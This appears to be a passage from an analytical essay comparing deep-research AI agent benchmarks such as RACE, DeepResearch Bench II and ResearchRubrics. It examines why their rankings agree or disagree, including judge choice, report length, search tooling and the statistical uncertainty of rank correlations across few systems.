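Three older agents appear on both the RACE and DeepResearch Bench II leaderboards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scores higher than OpenAI's on RACE (49.98 to 47.84) but lower on DeepResearch Bench II (39.98 to 43.00). Perplexity's agent scores lowest of the three on both. Both leaderboards use the same judge, so the reversal must come from differences in the tasks, criteria, scoring method or reports.

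Adding these three agents to LongCat's four systems gives seven, or 21 pairs, and the two benchmarks rank 19 of them the same way. Most of that agreement comes from the 12 pairs that compare a newer product with an older one, and the benchmarks agree on all 12. They agree on only seven of the other nine. Both methods detect that agents have improved, which is much easier than ranking two current products.

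### The same name can mean a different system

ResearchRubrics and RACE both put Google's agent ahead of OpenAI's in 2025 and OpenAI's ahead in 2026. On ResearchRubrics, when the judge gave no partial credit, Google led by 1.8 points in 2025, and ChatGPT led Gemini by 9.3 in LongCat's 2026 comparison. On RACE, a Google lead of 1.9 points became a ChatGPT lead of 4.7. Comparing RACE scores from 2025 with ResearchRubrics scores from 2026 would therefore make the methods appear to disagree.

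The reversal in both methods' rankings is more persuasive than their agreement in either year, because it suggests that the methods detected the same change in the products. Part of that change was the testers' choice of model. The LongCat team selected GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT and Claude Opus 5 for Claude, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, for Gemini. Gemini's last place therefore doesn't show how the best agent Google could offer would rank.

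Scores depend on the search tools as well as the model. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its developer's web search and 47.9% in their own framework, which searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. That 11-point gap is larger than most gaps between products. The benchmark's criteria also come from Wikipedia, which may favour their framework.

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 points on *DRBench Pro*, while ChatGPT beats Claude on two of LongCat's three public benchmarks. These results are hard to compare because *DRBench Pro* tested the models with web search, while the LongCat team tested complete deep research products.

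Kimi's ranks differ even more. Its commercial agent came first of ten in *FinResearchBench II*, but the Kimi-K3 model came eighth of ten in *RubricAtlas*, which also covers finance. Wang and colleagues ran every model with the same simple search tools, so Kimi's own product may have come first because it has better tools. The two benchmarks also use different criteria, which could explain the gap instead.

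Some public leaderboards mix setups and judges in a single table. Steel.dev warns that the rows in its DRACO leaderboard come from three judges and that the choice of judge shifts scores by 10 to 25 points. Anthropic reported the top rows itself, using a Claude judge. The table also mixes full research agents with ordinary models that have tools, so neighbouring rows may use the same questions but differ in both judge and setup.

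Huang and colleagues looked for rankings that hold despite such differences. Both their own results and selected measures from six earlier benchmarks put OpenAI's agents ahead of Perplexity's. But they chose measures similar to their own, and found exceptions for other measures and pairs of models. OpenAI's lead over Perplexity is probably real, at least for the versions tested, but it is less certain than agreement across six benchmarks suggests.

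### What does agreement show?

Two methods may rank systems alike because both track quality. They may also both reward length, or share a judge with particular tastes.

The 2025 results fit all three explanations. Google's reports for ResearchRubrics were the longest and Perplexity's were by far the shortest, and their scores followed the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for RACE and apparently also the main judge for ResearchRubrics.

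Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24–0.28 between report length and score for Google's and OpenAI's agents, and a weaker one for Perplexity's. Squaring the correlations for Google and OpenAI shows that length accounts for only 6–8% of the variation in scores among each agent's reports. The correlations don't show how much of the 11-point gap between Google and Perplexity comes from length, because each covers a single agent. Sharma and colleagues think longer reports mostly score higher because they contain more information, but acknowledge that only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant could confirm this.

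Wang and colleagues ran something close to that experiment on 30 reports. In their main results, a report that was 40% longer tended to score about 3 points higher. When they padded reports by 40% with irrelevant text, the main judge's scores rose by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of −0.9 to 3.2. Repeating paragraphs had a smaller effect. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the average score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21.

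The judge was therefore responding to content, and crude padding doesn't seem to help, though the interval still includes the full 3 points. Wang and colleagues also didn't test plausible filler on the right topic, which an agent inflating its reports would write.

LongCat's comparison provides a little evidence against the idea that methods agree because they share a judge. RACE ranked the four systems in the same order as ResearchRubrics, which used a different judge, but not in the same order as DeepResearch Bench II, which used the same one. However, this evidence rests on ChatGPT and Claude swapping places, and their scores were never more than 1.6 points apart.

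### Why three or four systems aren't enough

Three systems can be ranked in six orders, so two random rankings match one time in six. If one system is obviously weaker, as Perplexity's was in 2025, only the order of the other two is in doubt, and the rankings match by chance half the time. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, but this makes a chance match less likely only if the systems are close enough in quality for their order to be in doubt.

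A common way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation $r$ across $n$ systems is to convert it to another scale, where the standard error is easy to calculate:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calculates 95% intervals for correlations between rankings of AI agents in general. A correlation of 0.69 across 20 systems has an interval of 0.35 to 0.87, and one of −0.13 across 13 systems has an interval of −0.64 to 0.45. In LongCat's comparison, RACE and DeepResearch Bench II have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 across four systems. The same formula gives an interval of −0.70 to 0.996, which covers most of the possible range, though the formula is only a rough guide for such a small sample. It can't give an interval for three systems because it would divide by zero.

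Judges can rank systems identically overall and still disagree on individual questions. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges put three agents in the same overall order on ResearcherBench, for a correlation of 1. But they gave the same full order on only 15 of 65 individual questions (23%, compared with about 17% by chance). They did somewhat better at picking the same winner (57%, compared with 33% by chance).

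More systems would help only if some of them distinguish between the explanations. An agent that writes short but excellent reports would be especially useful, because it should rank high under a method that tracks quality and low under one that rewards length. Every method would have to grade the same saved reports, with judges from at least two model families. Du and colleagues' comparison of 16 systems comes closest, but it used no human-written rubrics and only one RACE judge.
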